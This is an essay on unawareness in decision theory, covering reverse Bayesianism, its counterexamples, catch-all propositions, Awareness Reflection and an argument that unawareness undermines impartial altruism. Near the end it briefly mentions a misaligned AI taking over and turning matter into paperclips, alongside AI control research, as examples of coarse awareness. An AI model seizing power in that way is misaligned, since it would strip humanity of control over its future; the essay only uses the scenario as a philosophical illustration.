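# Unawareness and awareness growth: reasoning about possibilities not yet conceived

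## New possibilities and the rule of reverse Bayesianism

In decision theory, unawareness is the inability to factor a possibility into a decision because one has not conceived of it. The standard theory of rational choice leaves no room for unawareness, because it assumes that an agent can list every way the world might turn out that matters to her choice, and it covers only how she should weigh these possibilities. In practice, such lists are incomplete. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, which dates from 1904. Some people at the time thought imported coal was a workable alternative. Climate change is now one of the best reasons for preferring hydropower, but it played no part in the decision because knowledge of the greenhouse effect became widespread only in the 1970s.

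Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of unawareness since the 1980s, and philosophers have joined them more recently. Much of this work concerns awareness growth, which happens when an agent starts to consider possibilities she had not conceived of before. Two questions then arise: how her beliefs should change, and whether she can prepare for possibilities she cannot yet describe. The answers also matter outside the theory of choice, because one recent line of argument uses unawareness to challenge impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good, counting all affected beings however distant in space or time.

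### Credence, expected value and conditionalisation

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Bayesian theory, the standard account of rational credence, requires an agent's credences in a complete set of rival possibilities to be non-negative and sum to one. The best-known argument for this requirement is about betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 back.

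Credences guide action through expected value, the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus she wants to eradicate from Australia. Her credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.9. Suppose she values eradication at 100, a failed release at −10 (the cactus survives and she has wasted her money) and carrying on as before at 0. Releasing the moth has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−10) = 89, so she should release it.

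An agent updates on evidence by conditionalisation. She sets her credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to one again. Her new credence in X after learning E is P(X and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) was above zero. For example, someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three possibilities who learns that the third is false ends up with 0.625 and 0.375 in the other two. The ratio between them stays at 5 to 3, which seems right because the evidence gave her no reason to favour one over the other.

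Now suppose the conservationist realises that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (The real moth, released in the 1920s, did wipe out the cactus, but some other predators introduced to Australia turned out badly.) Conditionalisation can't tell her what credence to give this new possibility, because both of its steps apply only to possibilities that already have one. She has nothing to strike out, and her existing credences already sum to one, so rescaling would not change them.

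### How unawareness differs from uncertainty

Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility if and only if she could factor it into her decision in the situation at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. The definition is deliberately broad. It counts early industrialists as unaware of global warming because they lacked the science, and it counts someone who compares careers by pay and hours as unaware of health if she has forgotten about it for the moment. The second case could be called a mistake, and Steele and Stefánsson accept that a different project could draw the line more narrowly, but the two gaps have the same effect on the decision the person is about to make.

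Unawareness differs from ordinary uncertainty. The conservationist who doubts whether the moth will eat the cactus has both outcomes on her list and a credence in each. Unawareness also differs from a credence of zero, as the economist Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. Someone with zero credence in an event is certain that it will not happen and would bet her entire wealth on that, whereas someone unaware of the event is also unaware of its negation and so has no view to bet on.

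### Expansion, refinement and the catch-all

Awareness can grow in two different ways, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with the example of a tenant. You rent a flat, have heard that the rent may go up, and are deciding whether to buy a flat elsewhere. Your aim is to make ends meet. At first you consider two possibilities: the rent rises, or it stays the same or falls. You have two possible actions, so there are four combinations of action and outcome for the rent.

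Then it occurs to you that the landlord might sell. If he does, the flat won't be available at any rent, so this possibility is inconsistent with both possibilities you already had in mind. Steele and Stefánsson call this kind of awareness growth "expansion". Your four combinations become six, including the original four, unchanged.

Next you hear that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would affect you if you buy. Rates can rise whether or not the rent does, so this is compatible with everything on your list. It splits an old possibility such as "buy, and the rent rises" into two finer ones, according to whether interest rates also rise. This is called refinement. If interest rates matter only to buyers, the six combinations become nine. Formally, the length of a possibility is the number of basic facts that hold in it. Refinement produces longer possibilities, whereas expansion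 adds possibilities without making any of them longer.

Many philosophers have treated every expansion as a refinement by adding a catch-all to the list, a proposition that stands for whatever possibilities the agent has left out. The tenant's list would then read "rent rises, rent stays or falls, something else", and thinking of a sale would only split "something else" in two. This is attractive because the list is complete from the start, and credences over it can sum to one without assuming that the agent has thought of everything. Some philosophers, including Chloé de Canson, hold that a rational agent would always give such a proposition some credence.

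Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the agent can make sense of the catch-all, "all other possibilities". To define it, she would need a total set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she has already considered. She has no access to such a set, because by assumption she cannot articulate some of its members, and the notion of a total set may not even be coherent. Their objection is to the word "all" rather than to vagueness, since people often hold credences in vague propositions. A defender can reply that the catch-all belongs to the theorist, who sees what the agent is missing and includes it in the model with an implicit credence of zero. Steele and Stefánsson grant that this suits some purposes, but the theorist's knowledge of what the agent is missing does not help her work out how to reason.

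They do allow a more modest catch-all, which covers only what the agent thinks she may have overlooked. But an agent can be unaware of her own unawareness, and a general rule for awareness growth has to cover that case too.

### The derivation of the rule

The most influential rule comes from *Reverse Bayesianism*, by the economists Karni and Vierø (2013). Most models of choice take the possible states of the world as given. Karni and Vierø build them from the available actions and possible consequences that the agent knows about. A state assigns one consequence to each action. An agent who knew which state was actual would therefore know what every available action would lead to, and would have nothing left to be uncertain about.

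With two actions and two consequences there are 2 × 2 = 4 states. Applied to the tenant, with the consequences "solvent" and "short of money", they look like this:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | solvent | short | solvent | short |
| Buy | solvent | solvent | short | short |

Suppose the tenant discovers a third consequence, homelessness. Each of the two actions can now lead to any of three results, so there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, the old four plus five in which at least one action leaves her homeless. This is an expansion of the state space. If she instead discovers a third action, such as moving in with relatives, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. This is a refinement, because each old state splits in two, depending on whether she would be solvent or short at her relatives'. Karni and Vierø's historical examples include syphilis, which was a new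 consequence of a familiar activity for Europeans after Columbus, and the nuclear chain reaction, which was a new action that produced electricity and explosions, things people could already produce by other means.

In the tradition of economics, Karni and Vierø derive credences from preferences. They suppose that the agent can rank her real actions and also imaginary bets on the states, whose prizes are lotteries over the consequences she knows. At each level of awareness these rankings satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory (they are complete and transitive, for example). A classic theorem by Anscombe and Aumann then shows that she chooses as if maximising expected value, and that only one set of credences fits her choices. So far nothing connects her credences before a discovery with her credences after it. Two further axioms do that for the discovery of a new consequence:

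- Invariant risk preferences: the agent's ranking of lotteries with known odds over the old consequences stays the same after the discovery.
- Awareness consistency: if two actions have the same results as each other in all the new states, the agent ranks them as she did before the discovery, on the strength of their results in the old states.

For new actions, a similar axiom applies to the old states and the groups of finer states that replace them.

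If two actions have the same outcome in every new state, the new states contribute equally to both expected values and cancel out. The agent's new comparison of the actions then depends only on the old states, weighted by her new credences. Awareness consistency requires this comparison to rank the actions as her old credences did, for every such pair. Since only one set of credences fits a given pattern of preferences, the new weights on the old states must be the old weights multiplied by a common factor, so their ratios stay the same, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

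The case for reverse Bayesianism depends mainly on the axiom of awareness consistency. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later proved that the axiom of invariant risk preferences is redundant, so anyone who rejects the rule but keeps expected utility theory has to explain why a discovery should change comparisons that do not depend on the new states.

Write P for the agent's credences before her awareness grows and P+ for those after. Steele and Stefánsson state the rule, reverse Bayesianism, in general form. For any two basic propositions A and B that were on her list, are inconsistent with each other and had credences above zero,

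P(A) / P(B) = P+(A) / P+(B).

Suppose the tenant has a credence of 0.4 that the rent will rise and 0.6 that it will stay or fall. She then thinks of the possibility that the landlord will sell, and gives it a credence of 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism requires the other two credences to keep their old proportions, so they become 0.32 and 0.48. The rule gets its name because conditionalisation reverses this change. If the tenant later learns that the landlord will not sell, she conditionalises by dividing 0.32 and 0.48 by 0.8, which returns her to 0.4 and 0.6.

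The restriction to inconsistent propositions is easy to overlook. Suppose the tenant also has a credence of 0.5 that her new neighbours will be noisy. The thought of a sale gives her no reason to change that credence, but it has lowered her credence in a rent rise from 0.4 to 0.32, so the ratio of the first to the second has risen from 1.25 to about 1.56. This doesn't violate the rule, because noisy neighbours and a rent rise can occur together. But if she thought noisy neighbours twice as likely as quiet ones, the rule requires her to still think so after the sale, or the interest rate, has occurred to her.

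Defenders of reverse Bayesianism, such as the philosopher Richard Bradley, think it has the same conservatism that makes conditionalisation attractive, since you change only what the new discovery gives you reason to change. The rule has counterexamples, but the argument for it is strong within Karni and Vierø's setting.

The original theorem assumes that every state the agent considered possible before a discovery remains possible after it. Scientific discoveries often violate this assumption, and Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) dropped it in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*. Their example is an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without the drug he will not be fit until next year, and thinks that with it he is equally likely to be fit next month or not until next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes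 it, he might never compete again, which is a new consequence, and he certainly will not compete next month, which rules out one of his two old states. The generalised rule preserves the ratios of probabilities only between old states that survive the discovery. Only one of the athlete's old states survives, so the rule does not constrain how he divides his credence between it and the new state.

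### What the rule leaves open

The rule does not determine the tenant's credence of 0.2 in the sale. Had she given the sale a credence of 0.01, her other credences would have become 0.396 and 0.594, and had she given it 0.9, they would have become 0.04 and 0.06. All three assignments satisfy the rule equally well. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but they reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply the credences an agent holds before any evidence comes in either. The comparison is fair, but it offers little help to the tenant, who has to decide this week.

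Refinement leaves a different gap, because the rule doesn't determine how to divide an old possibility's probability among the finer ones. In Schipper's example, an agent with credences of 2/3 in p and 1/3 in not-p becomes aware of a further proposition q. She might now assign 3/6 to p with q and 1/6 to each of the other three combinations. That keeps p twice as likely as not-p, but so would splitting p evenly, with 1/3 on each half. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2022) proposed an extra assumption, act independence, under which the probabilities of the new events are enough to fix the whole revised distribution, but it doesn't supply those probabilities.

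An agent with a catch-all can take the credence for a new possibility from it. In another of Schipper's examples, someone drawing balls from an urn gives credence 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to a catch-all for colours she has not yet seen. When a green ball turns up, she can divide that last 1/4 between green and the colours still unseen, and leave her credences in red and blue unchanged. Without a catch-all, all the credence for the new possibility has to come from the old ones.

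Schipper also thinks the rule places too much confidence in the agent's original credences. The list of possibilities behind them turned out to be defective, so he questions why she should keep their ratios. He shows how even slight doubt can matter. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that the right credences in p and not-p are 1/2 and 1/2, and 10 per cent confident that they are 2/3 and 1/3. She acts on whichever assignment she trusts most, so she starts with 1/2 and 1/2. Then she becomes aware of q. If there are ten equally good ways to extend the first assignment to cover q, each gets 9 per cent of her confidence. If she sees only one way to extend the second, that extension gets the full 10 per cent. She therefore acts on it, and to an observer she seems to have abandoned her old ratio for no reason.

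The result depends heavily on her acting on a single favourite assignment. An agent who averaged over all the assignments, weighted by her confidence in each, would have the same overall credence in p before and after, because every extension preserves its original ratio. So the example is evidence more against combining the rule with this way of handling doubt than against the rule itself.

### Preserved ratios and reversed rankings

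The best decision can change even if the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same. Suppose that renting is worth 10 to the tenant and buying is worth 5, whatever happens to the rent. If the landlord sells, buying is still worth 5, but renting leaves her homeless, which she values at −100.

| | Rent rises | Rent stays or falls | Flat sold | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
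| Credence before | 0.4 | 0.6 | none | | |
| Credence after | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.2 | | |
| Value of renting | 10 | 10 | −100 | 10 | −12 |
| Value of buying | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Before she thought of the sale, renting was clearly better. Afterwards its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, and buying is better by 17. She has followed the rule exactly. Awareness consistency also allows this reversal, because it preserves only comparisons between actions that have the same results in the new state, and here renting and buying have very different results.

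Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, proved more generally that the theory allows an agent's preferences over available actions to reverse arbitrarily when she discovers new consequences, even if an outside observer knows exactly how she ranks the consequences. Schipper reads their result as a criticism of how Karni and Vierø construct states, not of the rule about ratios. Discovering new actions is less disruptive. When the tenant thinks of moving in with relatives, each old state splits but keeps its total credence, and renting and buying have the same consequences as before, so neither changes in expected value.

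The tenant's decision depends on her credence in a sale, which the rule leaves open. Buying is better than renting if that credence exceeds 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent. Two tenants can therefore both keep their old ratios, yet one who settles on 3 per cent should stay and one who settles on 6 per cent should buy.

People seem to follow reverse Bayesianism when they encounter unforeseen events. *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker and colleagues, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments that found no systematic departure from the rule. But when participants could not reasonably have foreseen the event, they did not seem to expect any unknown event.

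## Counterexamples to the rule, and preparing for unknown possibilities

Reverse Bayesianism keeps old ratios fixed, which is sensible if the discovery has no bearing on the relative probability of two old possibilities, as with the tenant's noisy and quiet neighbours. But discovering a new possibility can be evidence about old ones, and an agent who kept her ratios would ignore that evidence. Steele and Stefánsson use this to construct counterexamples for both expansion and refinement.

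### A surprise party and a foreign film

Your partner tells you she is working late, but you see her walk into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely, relative to friendship, than it did before.

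Suppose, for example, that you began with credences of 0.8 in an affair and 0.2 in friendship. You now give the party a credence of 0.5, and you think there is a 0.9 chance that they are only friends if there is a party. If there is no party, your old credences stand. Your credence in an affair becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, and your credence in friendship becomes 0.55. Without any irrationality on your part, an affair has gone from four times as likely as friendship to slightly less likely.

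Steele and Stefánsson's case of refinement is about a cinema that shows only foreign-language films. You wonder whether tonight's film is in French or German, and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. Then you realise your enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is, because your French and German are poor. You know the owner is simple-minded, so you expect simple language, and you associate simple language with thrillers. You therefore become more confident that the film is a thriller. This time you have only split each old possibility in two, but the ratio between the probabilities of thriller and comedy has still changed.

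One could object that you knew about the owner all along, so your original credences were flawed. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you discovered the flaw only by becoming more aware, and they see no reason to preserve ratios you now know are faulty. Both everyday cases rely on their broad definition of unawareness, since you had presumably heard of surprise parties and of difficult French. Their example from the history of science doesn't rely on it, because nineteenth-century physicists had never entertained the special theory of relativity. Einstein's proposal changed physicists' relative confidence in two older hypotheses: that the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving, and that it doesn't.

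Karni and Vierø's theorem concerns fully specified states, so the party case does not refute it. Your credence is 0.4 in "affair and no party" and 0.1 in "friendship and no party", so the old ratio of 4 to 1 still holds between these narrower possibilities. It fails only for the broader propositions "affair" and "friendship", which are also compatible with the new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule may be defensible in its original setting but deny that it holds in general.

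### Awareness Rigidity and the coin

The surviving ratio suggests a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity: old credences stay the same conditional on how things were conceived before the growth. To state it exactly, take the propositions that covered every possibility the agent had in mind before the growth. Let T\* be whichever of them covers the fewest possibilities now. Then for every old proposition A,

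P+(A | T\*) = P(A).

In the party case, T\* is the proposition that there is no party. Your credence in an affair given no party is still 0.8, so you satisfy the rule. Steele and Stefánsson think defenders of reverse Bayesianism have really had this principle in mind, and Richard Bradley endorses essentially the same condition.

The film case is also a counterexample to this rule. Every old possibility splits and no new one is added, so T\* covers everything and conditioning on it makes no difference. Awareness Rigidity therefore requires your credence in a thriller to stay the same.

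Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a cleaner counterexample. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you have a credence of 0.5 in HEADS and 0.5 in TAILS. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so your credence in LION, the proposition that the coin lands with a lion face up, is also 0.5. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

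Reverse Bayesianism requires HEADS and TAILS to stay equally likely. They are the only two outcomes, so each keeps a credence of 0.5. HEADS and LION are also inconsistent and began equally likely, so LION must keep 0.5 too. But TAILS now includes both LION and Stonehenge, which leaves a credence of zero for Stonehenge, the design you have just become aware of.

The sensible response is to take the credence for Stonehenge from LION alone. If Stonehenge gets 0.1 and the coin is still fair, LION falls to 0.4. This also violates Awareness Rigidity. The narrowest proposition that used to cover everything is "LION or HEADS", and your credence in LION given that proposition is now 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44, whereas Awareness Rigidity requires it to stay at 0.5.

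Mahtani pairs the coin with a case that has the same form but calls for the opposite response. You are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a live-in landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, and since you take Bob to be the only tenant, "Bob" and "a tenant" are equivalent for you. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Here it seems right to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, and to let "a tenant" become more likely than "the landlord". If the new possibility gets 0.1 in both cases, the credences are:

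| | Old rival | Familiar version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | heads: 0.5 | lion: 0.4 | Stonehenge: 0.1 |
| Shower | landlord: 0.45 | Bob: 0.45 | other tenant: 0.1 |

Your credences had the same structure in both cases before the discovery, so no rule based only on that structure can give the right answer in both. Mahtani explains this by saying that you already had some attitude towards the new possibility, even though you could not consciously think of it. Suppose you found out that another tenant does live in the flat. You would be mildly surprised if this were your first visit to what looks like communal accommodation, but astonished if Bob and the landlord were close friends whom you had often visited. Mahtani argues that the difference must come from dispositions you had beforehand, and that in some cases these may amount to a credence, which you could then update by conditionalisation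 in the usual way.

If that is right, many textbook examples of unawareness are cases of inattention. The explanation is less convincing for ideas that need new concepts, and Mahtani leaves those cases aside. It is hard to see, for example, what disposition Iceland's planners could have had towards global warming in 1904.

### Attempts to save the rule

Steele and Stefánsson now defend only Restricted Reverse Bayesianism. On this principle, the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same if the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between them and Awareness Rigidity holds for both. They added the rigidity condition after Mahtani used the coin example against an earlier version. That version counted Stonehenge as irrelevant to HEADS versus LION because it is inconsistent with both, and so would have made a fair coin more likely to land tails because of a picture. The revised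 principle is immune to counterexamples, but only because its conclusion follows logically from its conditions. Steele and Stefánsson accept that it describes when the rule holds and gives no independent guidance.

Other defences try to keep the original rule. One holds that the discovery replaces the old propositions. "They are having an affair" would be a different proposition once you have thought of the party, so there would be no old ratio to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, since from your point of view you are asking the same question as before. Mahtani adds that if every growth in awareness replaced all the old propositions, reverse Bayesianism would have no content.

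Another defence divides the episode into two steps. Awareness grows first, in line with the rule, and separate learning then changes the ratios. In the party case, you would add the party while still thinking an affair four times as likely as friendship, and only then revise that ratio. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the two steps for you to learn from. Mahtani points out that if the new possibility enters with a credence of zero, conditionalisation can never raise it. And since almost any change in credence could be split up in this way, the defence makes the rule nearly impossible to violate.

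Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages but divides them differently. The agent first revises her set of possibilities, then extends her credences to the revised set. Roussos argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first stage before anyone can state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the second. This is reasonable, because the coin and shower cases differ in which old distinction should stay fixed. But the lists of possibilities in the two cases have the same form, so a theory of the first stage would have to use more than the lists.

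*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) defends the catch-all and treats all awareness growth as refinement. Critics object that nobody can sensibly assign a credence to a proposition whose content they can't specify. De Canson replies by imagining someone who is given a wrapped book and has heard only of novels and poetry collections. If she knows the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is probably something else. Familiar propositions can be just as opaque. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory of physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand neither any better than "some other theory".

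In *On Algebra Relativisation*, de Canson uses the argument against Steele and Stefánsson's own model. If a filmgoer can name only thrillers and comedies, then in the model she is certain that the film is one or the other, so she should be willing to bet her life on it. But being unable to name a third genre is different from believing that none exists. Steele and Stefánsson could reply that being offered such a bet would make her suspect she had missed something, and they allow a catch-all for an agent who suspects this. De Canson thinks she needs a catch-all even if the suspicion has not occurred to her, as long as she does not regard a third genre as impossible.

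De Canson claims only that the refinement view is a step towards formulating reverse Bayesianism properly, and does not defend reverse Bayesianism itself. The view helps with the coin example, because someone who had always left a credence of 0.1 for "tails, but no lion" would have started with a credence of 0.4 in LION and could keep it when she thought of Stonehenge. The view doesn't help with the film example, which was a case of refinement from the start.

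Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general conservative rule for awareness growth. They see no clear boundary between the credences that a new possibility affects directly and those it does not affect. However, they leave open whether Awareness Rigidity might hold for expansion.

Whether people follow the rule also seems to depend on the circumstances. According to Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues in *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, the experimental finding that people follow it applies when the new situation contains elements of the old one. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds that when a change of regime was possible, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one.

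### Planning for what one cannot describe

An agent can't prepare for possibilities she hasn't thought of unless she suspects that she is missing something. People often do suspect this, especially when a situation is new or complex, or resembles one that surprised them before. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried it at anything near the scale needed to combat climate change, and most of its potential side effects are unknown.

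A policymaker can represent this suspicion with what Steele and Stefánsson call a subjective catch-all, the modest kind that they allow. She gives it a credence and a value, as she would any other proposition, and maximises expected value.

Suppose that deploying the technology is better than not deploying it by 10 units in every outcome she can describe, and that she assigns those outcomes a total credence of 0.9 and the catch-all 0.1. The describable outcomes then add 0.9 × 10 = 9 units to the expected advantage of deploying. She should still refrain if she expects deployment to be more than 90 units worse under the catch-all, since the expected loss would then exceed 0.1 × 90 = 9 units. This kind of caution is therefore consistent with maximising expected value.

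One can also work backwards from her choice. If she prefers deployment in every outcome she can describe but still refrains, she must expect deployment to go badly in the catch-all. Her choice alone isn't enough to work out how badly, because that also depends on her credence in the catch-all. With a credence of 0.3, a gap of 24 would be enough for her to refrain.

This method works less well for anticipated refinement. Suppose she can describe one way geoengineering might cause severe smog, with natural systems otherwise unchanged, and suspects there are others. She can then put a smaller catch-all inside the smog outcome and compare her preferences with and without it. But if she suspects that every outcome on her list depends on some property she has never thought of, she has no fully described outcome to use as a baseline.

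Steele and Stefánsson largely accept that preparing for unknown possibilities is just ordinary decision-making, and take this as a reason to think that familiar methods still apply. Someone choosing between cycling and driving to work, for example, may consider "some unusual road incident" without listing the swooping magpies and collisions it covers. But she leaves out details because she thinks they don't matter, whereas a policymaker preparing for unknown possibilities leaves them out because she can't supply them.

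She can also try to overlook fewer possibilities. In scenario planning, analysts identify the main factors that separate good outcomes from bad ones and build scenarios from their extreme values. For future emissions, these factors include population change and the direction of technology. Steele and Stefánsson interpret this as an attempt to cover the possibilities in broad enough terms that later discoveries will only add detail and leave most relative credences unchanged. On this reading, reverse Bayesianism is something to aim for when preparing a decision, even though rationality does not require it.

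### Awareness Reflection

Expecting to become more aware also constrains what you should believe now. Suppose you have credences of 0.4 in sunny weather, 0.4 in cloudy weather and 0.2 in some kind of weather you have not thought of. If you expected to be less confident of sun once you learned what the third kind was, it would be odd not to lower your confidence now. Your future self would be just like you but more aware, so you should defer to her.

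Steele and Stefánsson call this principle Awareness Reflection. If you predict that the only thing that will happen between now and some later time is that you gain awareness, your current credence in any proposition should equal the credence you now expect to have at that time. If P₁+, P₂+ and so on are the credence functions you might end up with,

P(A) = P(you end up with P₁+) × P₁+(A) + P(you end up with P₂+) × P₂+(A) + …

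The principle does not apply if you expect something to interfere with your reasoning, such as a mind-altering drug or an experience that would transform your whole outlook.

Their formal argument for it is a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. It adapts Bas van Fraassen's argument for a similar principle about ordinary learning. Suppose you think there is a 0.5 chance that your credence in sun will be 0.4 once you are more aware. Awareness Reflection implies that, on the assumption that this happens, your credence in sun should be 0.4 now. Suppose it is 0.6 instead. A bookmaker sells you three bets:

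| Price | Payout |
|---|---|
| $30 | $100 if it is sunny and your later credence in sun is 0.4 |
| $30 | $60 if your later credence in sun is not 0.4 |
| $10 | $20 if your later credence in sun is 0.4 |

Each price is fair by your current credences, and you pay $70 in total. If your later credence is not 0.4, you collect $60 and have lost $10. If it is 0.4, you collect $20 from the third bet. The bookmaker then offers you $40 for a promise to pay him $100 if it is sunny, which is a fair price by your new credence. You owe him on this bet whatever you win on the first, so you have again received $60 and lost $10.

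This argument requires you to have credences about your own future credences and to be certain that nothing will interfere with your reasoning, but you don't need to know what you will become aware of. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that these conditions are demanding and offer a weaker version of the principle for cases where the conditional credences are undefined.

Awareness Reflection allows changes that reverse Bayesianism forbids. Suppose your credence is 0.4 in sun and 0.4 in cloud, and you think you are equally likely to end up with 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in cloud or with 0.2 in sun and 0.6 in cloud. Your expected future credence in each is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which matches your current credence, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you are certain that the ratio between them will change from 1:1 to either 3:1 or 1:3. Awareness Reflection is the weaker principle, since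 anyone who plans to follow reverse Bayesianism automatically satisfies it but the converse is false, and it is the only one of the two that the Dutch book supports.

A parallel principle applies to preferences. If you predict that you would rather stay at home once you are more aware, you should not prefer the beach now. Someone who did would be willing to pay to remove the option of staying at home, which would stop her from acting on better information. So the policymaker can't favour geoengineering today while predicting that greater awareness alone would turn her against it. She has to include any such worry in her current valuation, through the catch-all.

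### What could justify the number

Awareness Reflection makes the policymaker's present and predicted credences agree, but it doesn't determine what either should be or what value to assign to the catch-all. Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, show how to derive both a credence and a value from an agent's choices. If those choices satisfy their axioms, she acts as if she had a belief about how likely she is to discover unknown consequences, and a utility for consequences that she cannot imagine and that may not exist. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, extends the approach to problems with long time horizons.

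Like the theorem behind reverse Bayesianism, the resulting number describes an agent who already knows what she would choose, so it can't help one who is still deciding. Karni and Vierø suggest interpreting the utility as a measure of how much the agent likes being surprised. The philosopher Laurie Paul is more sceptical and thinks an agent in such cases can rely only on the value of discovery itself. Either might be a good enough reason to visit an arts festival in the hope of finding new artists, but would be a poor reason to deploy geoengineering, because the policymaker's taste for surprises has no bearing on how the technology would affect everyone else.

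Steele and Stefánsson appeal to experience instead: a policymaker might give the catch-all a negative value because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. This is at least the right kind of evidence, but the value she chooses depends on which precedents she counts. Early industrialists did not foresee climate change, but most people in the late 1960s also did not foresee that networked computers would let them look up most of human knowledge on a phone. In the example above, she also has to judge whether the danger is nearer to 50 units or to 150, since her decision depends on whether it exceeds 90.

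Steele and Stefánsson accept that her estimate may be rough or imprecise, but think she can often still compare her options. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such rough expected values fail when the stakes are cosmic.

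## The argument that unawareness leaves impartial altruism without guidance

DiGiovanni's sequence of posts *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025) argues that rough estimates of unknown effects can't guide an impartial altruist, whose actions may affect beings millions of years from now or in other galaxies. He thinks nobody today understands such effects well enough to justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. He accepts that honesty, compassion and concern for particular people can still guide the altruist.

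In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a similar predicament, which she called complex cluelessness. You have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argued that many priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, are in tension with a plausible rule for deciding in such cases. In a 2021 talk, Roussos raised unawareness as a problem for longtermists, who give priority to the far future. DiGiovanni regards unawareness as a major source of complex cluelessness but distinguishes the two, since someone could agree that unawareness calls for a new theory of choice and still think that actions can be compared.

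### Coarse awareness and missing hypotheses

Unawareness causes two problems here. The first is coarse awareness. People have conceived of the possibility that misaligned AI takes over, but it covers both worlds where the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and worlds where it leaves humans 1 per cent of the territory. These worlds differ enormously in value, and no one can list them all. The second is that some possibilities have not occurred to anyone, and these go into the catch-all.

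Ordinary uncertainty is easier to handle. Suppose B saves two more lives than A in one possible world, A saves one more life than B in another, and the second world is three times as likely. A is better, because when the lives are weighted by probability, its advantage outweighs B's by 3 to 2. You can work this out without knowing which world is actual, but you need to know how many lives each option saves in each world.

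DiGiovanni's main example is someone who wants to increase total welfare and is deciding whether to work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. At first the work looks clearly good, because it might stop AI from permanently disempowering humanity. Then she wonders whether humans would use the future better than AI would, since some human motives are frightening. Her research might also make AI companies complacent, draw people away from more useful work, or intensify a race that ends in war. If nobody from Earth settles space, alien civilisations might, and she has no idea whether that would be better or worse. By the end she is guessing whether the work would do more good than harm. DiGiovanni thinks the story shows that her verdict depends on choices she would find hard to justify, but he doesn't think it proves his conclusion.

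### Expected values that are ranges

An agent who can't justify choosing one probability distribution over others can keep a set of them, called her representor. Each distribution gives an action an expected value, and together these values make up the action's imprecise expected value, a range in which no figure is better justified than the rest. The range is not an estimate of a true figure that she would find by thinking harder.

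In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni counts action A as better than action B only if A's expected value is higher on every distribution in the representor. If A's advantage over B ranges from +2 to +5, A is better, even though nobody can say by how much. If it ranges from −3 to +5, A has the higher expected value on some distributions and B on others. The actions are then incomparable, meaning that neither is justifiably judged better and they are not judged equal.

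Incomparability differs from a tie. If A and B were exactly equal, adding 1 to A's value would make A better. But if A's advantage over B ranges from −3 to +5, adding 1 only shifts the range to −2 to +6, which still doesn't determine which action is better. One could choose A because the midpoint of the original range is +1, but this weights the two ends equally, and DiGiovanni sees no more reason for equal weights than for any others.

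He admits that the ends of the range are arbitrary too. He argues that putting vague beliefs into numbers always involves some arbitrariness about where the range ends, whereas choosing a single figure adds a claim the evidence doesn't support. But the choice of ends can determine whether A is better. If the lower end is −0.1, the actions are incomparable, and if it is +0.1, A is better. An agent may be unable to justify either figure over the other.

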